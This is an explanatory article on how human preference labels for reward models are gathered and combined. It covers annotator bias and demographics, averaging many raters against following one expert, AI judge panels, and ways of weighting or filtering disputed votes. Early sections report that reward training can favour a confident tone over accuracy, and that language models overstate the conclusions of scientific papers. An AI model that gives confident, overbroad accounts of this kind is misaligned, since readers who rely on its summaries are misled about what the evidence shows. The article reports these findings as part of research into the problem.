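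The researchers checked only about 50 or 60 outputs of each kind, so confident outputs may not really have contained more errors than cautious ones. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, so there was less text that could contain errors. But the 22-point gap between the two groups on confident outputs is too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers' own judgements are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were looking for.

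Overall quality scores also tended to be higher for outputs that sounded confident. A separate group of crowdworkers rated each output from 1 to 5, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the output seemed to others. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, factual errors and inconsistencies lowered overall scores much less than a refusal to answer did. Training on such scores would give a reward model a strong signal to favour a confident tone and only a weak signal to favour accuracy.

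There is some evidence that training on human preferences makes models sound more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained by reinforcement learning on such preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. They also note that another model, Command 52B, was rated well despite sounding less assertive, so quality doesn't require a confident tone.

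OpenAI's closely supervised annotators were better placed than these crowdworkers to catch errors, and they had a short post to check against. Hosking and colleagues suggest a trained, well-motivated pool of annotators as a partial remedy. However, OpenAI's comparisons showed a high tolerance for a single invented fact, which suggests that such a pool still lets some errors through.

Confident errors in research summaries are often claims that are too broad. A paper might report that a drug reduced pain in the patients studied, and a summary might state that the drug reduces pain. The broader claim is not obviously invented, and it is shorter and clearer than an accurate version with all the qualifications, so an annotator without specialist knowledge could easily prefer it.

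In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to be worse than older ones. Human feedback could be part of the reason, but a comparison of finished models can't separate its effect from that of the rest of their training. All ten models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

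### Whose taste is being averaged?

Some shared preferences are not mistakes. People differ in what they consider important in a story, and a pooled reward model reflects the people who judged the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues published an anonymous, voluntary survey of 21 of their roughly 80 annotators. Of the respondents, about 62% were women, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and 85% had a university degree. About 43% were in their twenties, and none was 60 or older.

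The survey gives only a rough picture of whose choices shaped the reward model. Three quarters of the annotators did not take part, and each respondent counts equally in the percentages, even though an annotator who made 3,000 comparisons had far more influence on the model than one who made 100.

Hagendorff and Fabi infer that the final summaries probably under-represent information of interest to older and non-binary people. This is plausible, because research shows that people pick out what seems relevant to them when they summarise. But Hagendorff and Fabi did not check any summaries for this bias, and the annotators had instructions to convey what mattered in the post, regardless of their own interests.

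The mix of annotators can change how a model behaves, at least on more sensitive material. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers to prompts about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

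The researchers then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the results. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or White participants' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings. Models trained on ratings from the more generous groups therefore did worse, perhaps because generous ratings change a model less during training.

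These effects are real but modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points, roughly seven times the difference between training on women's and men's ratings. If the effect changes linearly with the share of women, moving from 62% women, as in OpenAI's survey, to 50% would change toxicity by less than half a point. Toxicity ratings also varied widely among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 to 0.44, so demographic categories explain only part of why people disagree.

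These results don't measure how annotators' backgrounds affect summaries. The prompts concerned gender, and identity probably matters more there than in a post about pet care. But most of OpenAI's Reddit posts were about relationships, and people of different ages or cultures may well disagree about which details of a quarrel belong in a summary.

Recruiting a wider range of annotators would change the average judgement but would not necessarily preserve the variety of their views. Chua and colleagues point out that even a diverse group can produce a reward model that reflects a single view if training reduces all the group's disagreements to one score.

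In OpenAI's project, the researchers' taste probably mattered more than the annotators' backgrounds. Supervision fixed the copying problem by bringing annotators closer to the researchers' standard, including any bias in it. Stiennon and colleagues considered this acceptable for summaries, where they thought it fairly clear what makes a summary good. For tasks on which people disagree about how a model should behave, they recommended hiring annotators from the groups the model would affect and letting them help define good behaviour.

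Hagendorff and Fabi reject this distinction. They argue that automatic summaries could come to influence how people see the world, so it matters who decides what to leave out. OpenAI's position seems reasonable for the post about flea treatments, but it is much weaker for news, where the choice of facts can favour one side of a dispute even if every sentence is accurate.

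## Is it better to average many annotators or follow one expert?

Averaging many annotators works better than following one expert unless the annotators share a large bias, which adding more annotators doesn't remove. Crowdworkers with little training have made shared mistakes about summaries that more votes would probably not fix. OpenAI's 2020 project avoided choosing between the two approaches by training many annotators to apply a few researchers' standard.

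### What averaging removes

Suppose every summary has a true quality, and each annotator's score misses it by a shared bias, $b$, plus independent noise with variance $v$. If $n$ annotators score a summary, the expected squared error of their average is

$$\text{error} = b^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

Averaging reduces the noise but not the bias, which every score contains. The sum of $n$ independent errors, each with variance $v$, has variance $nv$, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, leaving $v/n$.

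Say an expert has no bias and a noise variance of 1, while each annotator has a noise variance of 4.

| Judges | Shared bias | Bias squared | Noise | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One annotator | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Five annotators | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Six annotators | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 80 annotators | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 80 annotators | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

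If the annotators share a bias of 0.5, the average of six has less error than the expert, while the average of five has slightly more. If they share a bias of 1, that bias alone produces as much error as the expert makes in total, so averaging any number of annotators can't do better than the expert.

A bias is harmful when it favours some summaries over others, for example fluent ones over accurate ones. Raising every score by the same amount would be harmless, since it would never change which of two summaries scored higher.

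Experts can be biased too, and asking the same expert again does not remove the bias. If the expert's bias is 0.5, their squared error rises to 1.25. Averaging at least 17 annotators then gives a lower error, even if the annotators share a bias of 1.

The formula describes people who score the same summary, but a reward model trained on many annotators' choices also averages out noise by learning from similar pairs. With enough comparisons, most of the remaining error comes from the annotators' shared bias and the model's own limits. With as many comparisons from one expert, the model would learn the expert's bias instead, so the better choice would depend largely on whose bias was smaller. However, one person could hardly have supplied OpenAI's 65,000 comparisons, which took thousands of hours.

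### Finding the expert

In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), an early version of *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick use one economist's record to show how hard it is to identify the best judge in advance. In January 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sung Won Sohn had made the most accurate forecasts in a panel of about 50 economists over the previous six months. Over the next six months, he ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

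Luck alone can make an annotator look like an expert. If 80 annotators would each agree with the researchers 73% of the time in the long run, and the researchers check each of them on 100 comparisons, the top annotator will probably score about 84% despite being no better than the others.

Mannes and colleagues compared three strategies: follow the person with the best record, average everyone, or average a small group with the best records. They used about 31,700 laboratory estimates of quantities such as distances and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The table shows how much smaller each strategy's error was than an average individual's. The small-group results are averaged over group sizes from two to ten.

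| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in the last round | 12% | 15% |
| Best person over all earlier rounds | 25% | 10% |
| Everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Small group, chosen on the last round | 34% | 26% |
| Small group, chosen on all earlier rounds | 42% | 24% |

Small groups beat the apparent best person in every case, and did about as well as the whole crowd or better. The three best forecasters from the last round were enough to beat the full average in the economic data, while in the laboratory data it took seven people with good long-term records. Soll describes a similar result in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. The ten economists with the best records over five quarters were more accurate than the full panel, and adding more forecasters made their average worse.

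A small group is also less sensitive to a mistake in choosing its members. In the worked example with a shared bias of 0.5, suppose someone picks the real expert 80% of the time and an ordinary annotator otherwise. The expected squared error is 1.65, slightly worse than averaging three ordinary annotators (1.58). But a group of two real experts and one annotator mistaken for an expert has an error of 0.69, which is lower than the error of one real expert.

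People tend to underrate averaging. Mannes and colleagues described five forecasters of film attendance whose typical errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people, and asked 96 adults how large the error of their average forecast would be. Of these, 67 answered 30, as if averaging the forecasts just averaged the errors. If the forecasters erred independently and were as likely to guess too high as too low, the average forecast would have a typical error of about 15. The best forecaster would still be more accurate than the average, but one would have to know who that was to follow them.

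These studies used questions with known numerical answers, so the researchers could rank people by past accuracy. To rank judges of summaries, researchers first need a standard for what makes a summary good.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same summaries

Gillick and Liu (2010) tested whether crowdworkers could reproduce experts' rankings in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*. Eight experts at the Text Analysis Conference, which runs tests of language software, had scored 100-word summaries of sets of ten news articles. Gillick and Liu took eight systems' summaries and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to score them from 1 to 10. Two workers scored each summary.

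One of the eight systems simply copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Experts and crowdworkers both gave it the highest score for language, as one might expect of text written by a journalist, but the experts ranked it sixth for overall quality while the crowdworkers ranked it first. Gillick and Liu suggest that amateurs either care more about readability than content or find it easier to recognise.

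Their data allow a rough test of the formula. Two crowdworkers who scored the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average, and the spread of these differences implies a variance of about 4.9 per score. The experts were more consistent, but when some systems had submitted identical summaries, the same expert gave both copies the same score only 53% of the time. Combining this inconsistency with the differences between experts' average scores gives a variance of about 1.3.

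The crowdworkers also rated the copying system about 1.3 points higher than the experts did, relative to the other seven systems. Squaring this bias gives 1.7, which is more than one expert's total error. So on summaries like these, no number of crowdworkers would match a single expert. The estimate is crude, and it treats the experts' average as the truth, but Gillick and Liu also thought that more workers per summary probably wouldn't reproduce the experts' ranking.

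The comparison was not entirely fair to the crowdworkers. To save time, Gillick and Liu showed them two reference summaries instead of the articles, which may have made content harder to judge.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a larger study, collected ratings of 16 models' summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Five crowdworkers and three experts who had each written about summarisation research rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Both groups were given the articles and the same instructions, but their average ratings were almost uncorrelated.

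Three summaries of a story about a royal guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace show how the groups differed. Fabbri and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they may be clearer than typical cases.

| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowdworkers | Fluency, experts | Fluency, crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and accurate | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Readable, with factual errors | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
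| Accurate, with repeated words | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The experts distinguished factual errors from bad writing. The crowdworkers gave all three summaries middling scores and rated the accurate but repetitive one as less consistent with the article than the one with factual errors. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the workers' overall impression of a summary affected all four of their ratings.

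Noise alone does not explain the lack of correlation between the crowdworkers' and experts' ratings. The crowdworkers' agreement with each other was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly higher than the experts' initial 0.41. With agreement of 0.49, the average ratings of two separate groups of five crowdworkers should have a correlation of about 0.83. The crowdworkers therefore seem to have measured something fairly reliably, but not what the experts measured, and hiring more of them would only have made that measurement more precise.

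Experience makes a large difference in spotting errors. *LongEval* (2023) tested applicants on summaries with deliberately inserted mistakes. Mechanical Turk workers with good approval records classified 62% correctly, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience. If the workers' errors were independent, a majority vote of about 27 of them would be as accurate as one freelancer.

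The workers' errors were probably not independent. If half the summaries contained mistakes, independent workers with 62% accuracy would have a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.06, but these workers' agreement was 0.15. This implies an error correlation of about 0.1, so any number of such workers would be worth at most about ten independent ones, whose majority vote would be right less than 80% of the time.

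The experts' advantage is clearest for accuracy, because anyone can check a disputed fact against the article. It is harder to say who is right about relevance, because a crowdworker who finds a different part of the story important may just have different interests from the expert. Even after reviewing their scores, the experts in *SummEval* still disagreed most about relevance and coherence.

### Specialists as annotators for reward models

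Ordinary annotators may become less useful as reward models improve. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models and automatic measures already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can improve them further. In terms of the formula, new annotators whose shared bias is larger than the current model's would make the model worse, however many there were.

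There is little direct evidence on whether specialists' choices produce better reward models than ordinary annotators' choices. The MultiPref dataset of chatbot answers would allow a good test, because half of its judgements come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and half from ordinary crowdworkers. One could train a reward model on each group's choices and test both models on both groups' choices. *ResponseRank* trains on both groups' judgements together, so its results do not show which group's judgements are more useful.

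The advantage of specialists probably depends on the text. A specialist can recognise when a summary of a medical paper makes a claim that goes beyond the evidence, but it is less clear what expertise would help with a summary of a Reddit post about a first date, apart from practice in careful reading.

### What a single standard offers

Accuracy, coverage and brevity often conflict in a short summary. One expert can settle the conflict the same way each time, for example by rejecting a summary that contains an invented fact unless the alternative omits the writer's main question. Annotators with different priorities can't do this as a group, even if each is perfectly consistent.

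Suppose three annotators compare an accurate, a full and a brief summary of the same post. The first ranks them accurate, full, brief. The second ranks them full, brief, accurate, and the third brief, accurate, full. The accurate summary beats the full one, the full one beats the brief one, and the brief one beats the accurate one, each by two votes to one. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking. A pooled reward model, which ranks summaries by their Borda count, would give all three the same score, although none of the annotators considers them equal.

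Averaging numerical scores avoids circular preferences and produces a consistent trade-off, but that trade-off may not match anyone's priorities and can shift when annotators join or leave. An expert's standard is easier to explain. If a summary gets a low score, the expert can say why, and the developers can decide whether they agree.

However, one person is not always consistent. Gillick and Liu first asked crowdworkers to compare summaries in pairs, but found that a single worker sometimes preferred one summary to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. This was one reason they switched to scores. Experts may contradict themselves less often, but those at the Text Analysis Conference did not always give identical summaries the same score.

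A single standard also excludes other reasonable trade-offs. Someone skimming a hundred posts may want the briefest summary that identifies the problem, while someone about to give advice needs the details. An expert who puts accuracy first would always choose the accurate wedding-dress summary, and the training data would not show that four in seven annotators preferred the fuller one. Pooling the votes at least keeps the difference between the two scores small.

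Following one expert makes sense when a developer wants summaries for a known purpose, such as a newsletter with a house style. It is much harder to justify for a summariser that serves millions of people with different needs.

### OpenAI's researchers as the standard

OpenAI's 2020 project combined the two approaches. Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They also hired a few annotators and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger group, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. Because the researchers trained annotators and kept those who agreed with the team, the group came to approximate the team's own standard.

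Training and selecting the annotators reduced their shared bias relative to the researchers' standard, and the large number of comparisons reduced the effect of noise. Neither could bring the researchers' standard closer to what readers would have wanted.

Selecting annotators by their agreement with researchers works only if that agreement is a good sign of quality, which it may not be for other tasks. Gooding and Mansoor note that when Anthropic trained chatbots on human choices in 2022, its researchers agreed poorly with the crowdworkers on average. Anthropic's team also found that this agreement did not reliably indicate the overall quality of the conversations.

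Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with Stiennon and colleagues did not improve OpenAI's reward model either. This situation differs from the one in the research on small groups. In a forecasting panel, a weak member's forecast dilutes the average for a question that better forecasters have also answered. Most of OpenAI's annotators judged different pairs, so dropping the weaker ones also removed examples that nobody else had judged. The researchers had also already dismissed the worst annotators during the project.

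### Does discussion make judges more accurate?

The researchers can't be treated as a single expert, because they often disagreed when they judged summaries separately. Their agreement rate ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

Discussion could raise agreement by correcting mistakes, such as when one researcher points out an invented fact that another missed. If such corrections explained the whole increase, the model used earlier for OpenAI's agreement rates implies that each researcher's accuracy rose from about 84% to 97%. But agreement would rise just as much if the researchers simply conformed, a possibility Hagendorff and Fabi raised, and their accuracy might then not improve at all.

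Fabbri and colleagues held a second round in which their three experts saw each other's scores and reconsidered any that differed by more than two points. Agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, though some of the increase was inevitable because the procedure targeted the largest disagreements. The researchers warned that the second round could pull scores towards the first-round average and undermine the benefit of separate opinions, so they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

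Averaging works best when people's errors point in different directions, but discussion can push them in the same direction. Soll recommends asking for advice without first revealing one's own estimate, since people tend to adjust their answers towards a number they have heard. Judges comparing summaries could first record their choices separately, to keep their opinions independent, and then discuss the cases on which they differ, so that they can correct plain mistakes.

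Discussion cannot produce a correct answer when people disagree about the goal. Stiennon and colleagues thought researchers' choices would probably be the wrong standard for such tasks. The formula does not apply to these tasks either, because it assumes there is a true quality against which each judge's error can be measured.

### One AI judge or a panel?

Using a single AI model to choose between summaries is a cheap way of following one expert. The model can label any number of pairs, but the same biases affect all its labels. In Google's experiment on the Reddit data, people liked a summariser trained on the choices of one model, PaLM 2, as much as one trained on the pooled human choices, so a single judge can be good enough for this task.

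Averaging can also be applied to AI judges. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel also showed less bias towards text from its own members' model families.

Later results are less encouraging for averaging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge did about as well as a panel of nine on one task and better on three others. In three of the four tasks, the judges decided how short statements relate to each other, and the majority answer from 100 human annotators counted as correct. In the fourth, they chose the better of two chatbot answers.

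| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does one statement follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Does one statement follow from another? (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which chatbot answer is better? (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The researchers needed the correct answers to identify the best judge, so this does not mean that one should just use the best judge. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Using the winner from one task on the next could go wrong in the same way as following Sohn's forecasts.

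Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly helped, because the nine models on the panel shared so many mistakes. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors even more alike. Human annotators' errors seem more independent. The paper estimates that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three inference tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

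Larger panels have the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested how well 32 models' votes matched the way people had split on each question, comparing the panel's squared error with that of a few people drawn at random. On the three inference tasks, the 32 models did only as well as about 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Adding any number of models of the same kind would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. The bias and noise formula predicts this levelling off, because adding models does not reduce the error they share.

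A small panel of model judges can be more accurate if it includes some that are not among the best individually. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them, which made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The gains are small, but they qualify the advice to average the top few judges, because a weaker judge can be more useful than a strong one that repeats the panel's mistakes.

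None of those tests used summaries. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did, comparing ten AI judges' scores with human ratings of summaries, including those in *SummEval*. The best judge depended on the quality being measured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether a summary stuck to its source but one of the weakest judges of whether it was complete, so a developer who relied on it alone would have had a poor measure of completeness.

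The researchers then trained a separate predictor for each judge, which used features such as a text's length, complexity and topic to estimate how likely that judge was to agree with the human rating. For each new summary, their system picked the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averaged their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. Juries of about five to eight judges worked best, and larger ones did slightly worse.

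This method had a higher average correlation with human ratings than any single judge or fixed panel, for three qualities of summaries and the same three qualities of answers based on retrieved documents. For example, its rank correlation was 0.68 when judging whether answers stuck to their sources. A fixed panel with weights fitted to human ratings came close, at 0.65. The best single judge reached 0.63, which was better than the 0.58 from a plain average of all ten judges.

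The method still needs human ratings, because the predictors learn from them which AI judges to trust. If the human raters share a bias, the system will favour AI judges with the same bias. The predictors also generalised only partly to subjects outside their training data.

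## What can be done with disagreement besides outvoting it?

Developers can drop disputed comparisons, give more weight to reliable annotators, record how the votes split, or fit separate reward models to different annotators. The evidence on summaries does not support dropping disputed pairs. Recording the split tends to make a reward model's confidence more realistic, but it requires several votes per pair or graded answers. Separate models have better predicted the choices of annotators who each made thousands of comparisons.

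The right treatment depends on why annotators disagree. If an annotator missed an invented fact, the vote is an error and should count for less. If two summaries are about equally good, the split is the correct answer. If annotators want different things, no single score can satisfy them all.

### Dropping disputed comparisons

The case for filtering out contested pairs is that pairs on which annotators agree should contain fewer errors. In the most direct test, Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models with 13 billion parameters on four sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a random sample, and a mixture of contested and uncontested pairs. The model trained on the mixture was the most accurate on 1,267 other pairs.

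The table shows the rank correlations between the four models' scores and the expert ratings in *SummEval*. It includes ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, for comparison.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
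| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| None (ROUGE-1) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The high-agreement and mixed sets seem to teach different qualities, which makes sense if people agree more readily about plain errors than about what matters in a story. But the random set casts doubt on this pattern. Gooding and Mansoor note that its agreement levels were close to the mixed set's, yet its correlation with consistency was almost twice as high. The particular 2,000 pairs chosen may therefore matter as much as how far annotators agreed on them.

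The correlations are also less precise than they look. ROUGE correlates only weakly with ratings of single summaries, so a figure of 0.53 suggests that the table ranks whole systems, of which *SummEval* has only 16. With so few, chance can easily move a rank correlation by 0.2. The low-agreement set did worst on every quality, so the safest conclusion is that nearly even votes make poor training data on their own. Selecting pairs by agreement brought no clear advantage over choosing them at random. Averaged over the four qualities, the random set did best, at 0.63, and the high-agreement and mixed sets both came to 0.57.

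Gooding and Mansoor also trained small summarisers against the four reward models. The mixed set again did best and the low-agreement set worst, but the only measure was ROUGE, a poor guide to which of these summaries readers would prefer.

OpenAI's own attempts at filtering, by the confidence of the label and by the quality of the annotator, did not help either.

Filtering can also leave a minority's preference less represented in the reward model's training data than a majority vote does. If 70% of annotators prefer the fuller of two summaries and three annotators chosen at random judge each such pair, all three will choose the fuller summary 34.3% of the time and the briefer one 2.7% of the time. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the fuller summary wins 93% of the remaining comparisons, compared with 78% under a majority vote and 70% if each vote is counted separately.

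Another option is to filter out annotators who contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes this as the simplest use of consistency checks, but warns that it may discard valid judgements along with the noise. Filtering suits cases where only a few identifiable annotators or questions cause the trouble. Otherwise, the paper suggests giving inconsistent answers less weight rather than discarding them.

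Gooding and Mansoor suggest automatically generating the pairs that people agree on most, those in which one summary is plainly worse. A developer could, for example, damage the grammar of a good summary. Annotators could then spend their time on close comparisons, where their judgement is harder to replace.

### Working out who is reliable

Reliability weighting keeps every vote but gives more weight to votes from reliable annotators. It is hard to tell who is reliable without an answer key. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a solution that researchers still use. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) explains that this method infers the true answers and the annotators' reliability together.

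A simple version starts with the majority choice on each pair and counts how often each annotator matches it. It then decides each pair again, giving more weight to those who matched more often, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. If annotator $j$ is right with probability $p_j$ and errors are independent, the appropriate weight is

$$w_j = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The 90% annotator therefore outweighs two 70% annotators, whose combined weight is 1.69. If both of them disagree with the 90% annotator, there is about a 62% chance that the 90% annotator's choice is the better one.

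Weighting votes by annotators' reliability can improve on a majority vote, but the gain depends on how reliability is estimated. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated votes by three, five or seven annotators on whether products belonged in a category. Dawid and Skene's method recovered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the correct labels than a majority vote. A simpler rule, which raised an annotator's weight after each agreement with the consensus, barely beat the majority vote at best and gave identical results with three votes. Annotators who agreed with the consensus more often than not eventually reached the maximum weight, so experts and mediocre annotators had the same influence.

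Summary comparisons would probably benefit less from Dawid and Skene's full method, which learns what kind of mistake each annotator makes, such as missing products that belong in a category. Its lead over the majority vote grew to 8.7–10.8 points when the simulated annotators mostly made that mistake, and shrank to 3.0–3.5 points when none was hostile. In a pairwise comparison, annotators choose only between the first summary and the second, so there are fewer kinds of mistake to learn. The method also needs several votes on many pairs, which OpenAI mostly did not collect.

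### Learning scores and reliability together

Annotators need not judge the same pairs if the model learns reliability and scores at the same time. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add one number per annotator to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{annotator } s \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

Here $\beta_s$ measures the reliability of annotator $s$ and is unrelated to the drift penalty. When $\beta_s$ is 1, the annotator follows the shared scores as the ordinary model assumes. At 0, the annotator picks at random, and at −1, the annotator tends to pick the option with the lower score. If A scores one point higher than the other option, these three annotators choose A 73%, 50% and 27% of the time, respectively.

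The researchers tested the method on two real sets of comparisons. In one, 4,091 workers had made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. Estimating reliability raised the share of pairs ordered correctly from 79.01% to 79.21%. In the other, 624 workers had judged which of two passages was harder to read, and the share rose from 68.04% to 69.59%. An older method of the same kind reached 70.02% on the passages.

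The gain on faces may have been small because the organisers had already removed the worst workers. Shejole and colleagues added artificial workers who answered at random, always chose the same side or deliberately chose wrongly. In the most extreme test, these made up 44% of all workers. Methods that estimate reliability stayed accurate, while the others became much less accurate. OpenAI had trained its annotators and dismissed the weakest, so its data should resemble the cleaned face comparisons more than those with artificial workers added.

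The questions in both datasets have correct answers, since each person has an age and each passage has a standard reading level. When annotators differ in taste, the same formula can count a minority's votes in reverse. Suppose 70% of annotators always choose the fuller of two summaries and 30% always choose the briefer. An ordinary pooled reward model scores the fuller summary 0.85 higher. The reliability model can fit every choice by setting $\beta_s$ to 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, and it then pushes the scores as far apart as it can. Each vote for the briefer summary then counts as evidence that the fuller one is better.

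Real annotators agree on too much for such a complete reversal. An annotator who shares the majority's view of accuracy but prefers brevity would get a reliability between 0 and 1. Their votes would then count for less even on pairs where one summary invents a fact, even though their judgement of facts is sound.

### Doubting single votes

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights comparisons instead of people. During training, it keeps a comparison at full weight if the model's ranking matches the recorded choice, and adjusts the weight only if they differ. When the researchers flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels in a preference dataset, the policy trained on them with this method was still preferred to one trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation on the original labels.

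However, the paper proves that with one vote per comparison, any such method can identify flipped labels only where the gap between the two scores is large, on a scale that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Intuitively, this is because honest annotators sometimes pick the lower-scored summary too. With 65,000 comparisons, a vote for the lower-scored summary is almost certainly an error only if honest annotators would cast it less than once in 65,000 times, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires a gap of about 11 points. The wedding-dress summaries differed by 0.29. On pairs that close, a single contrary vote could be a mistake or a considered preference, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

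Some disagreement comes only from how people use a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits each annotator's ratings with a straight line, whose slope shows how far their ratings move when a reward model's score rises by one point. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj blends each annotator's slope $\hat\alpha_j$ with the average slope:

$$\alpha_j = \omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\bar\alpha, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

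$\tau^2$ is how much slopes really vary between people, and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in this person's own slope. If the uncertainty is three times the real variation, the person's own slope gets a weight of a quarter. The more ratings someone has, the closer their final line is to their own rather than to the average.

Adjusting for differences in how people use the rating scale reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale, in ratings of chatbot answers by 1,394 people. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a person's scale cannot change which answer that person rates higher. OpenAI's pairwise comparisons avoid most of the problem of differing scales, because an annotator who is generous to everything still has to choose one summary. The adjustment could be useful for OpenAI's nine-point confidence scale,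 on which one person's "definitely better" may be another's "probably better".

### Recording how the votes split

Instead of deciding who is right, a developer can train the reward model on the division of votes. If a share $c$ of annotators chose A, the loss for the pair is

$$-\,c\,\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-c)\,\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The share $c$ is called a soft label. For the four-to-three vote on the wedding-dress summaries it is 0.57, while the majority label would be 1. The formula averages the ordinary losses for the seven votes. For a pooled reward model that already trains on every vote, soft labels therefore change only the weighting, so that a pair with seven votes no longer counts seven times as much as a pair with one. Otherwise, they make a difference only compared with majority labels. Most of OpenAI's pairs have a single vote, so their soft labels are 0 or 1 anyway.

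Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on chatbot answers labelled with either the vote shares or the majority choice, then tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The table includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what people chose. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

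| Training data | Benchmark | Accuracy, vote shares | Accuracy, majority | Brier, vote shares | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Training on vote shares gave better predictions than training on majority labels in three of the four rows. On PPE-P, the models trained on majority labels did worse than a constant guess of 50%, because they were often confident and wrong. The exception was MultiPref tested on RewardBench, where training on majority labels did better on both measures. RewardBench mostly tests answers with a clear winner, which may favour a model that makes confident predictions.

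A reward model can make better predictions on average without being able to recognise disputes. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested still lacked this ability after training on every vote.

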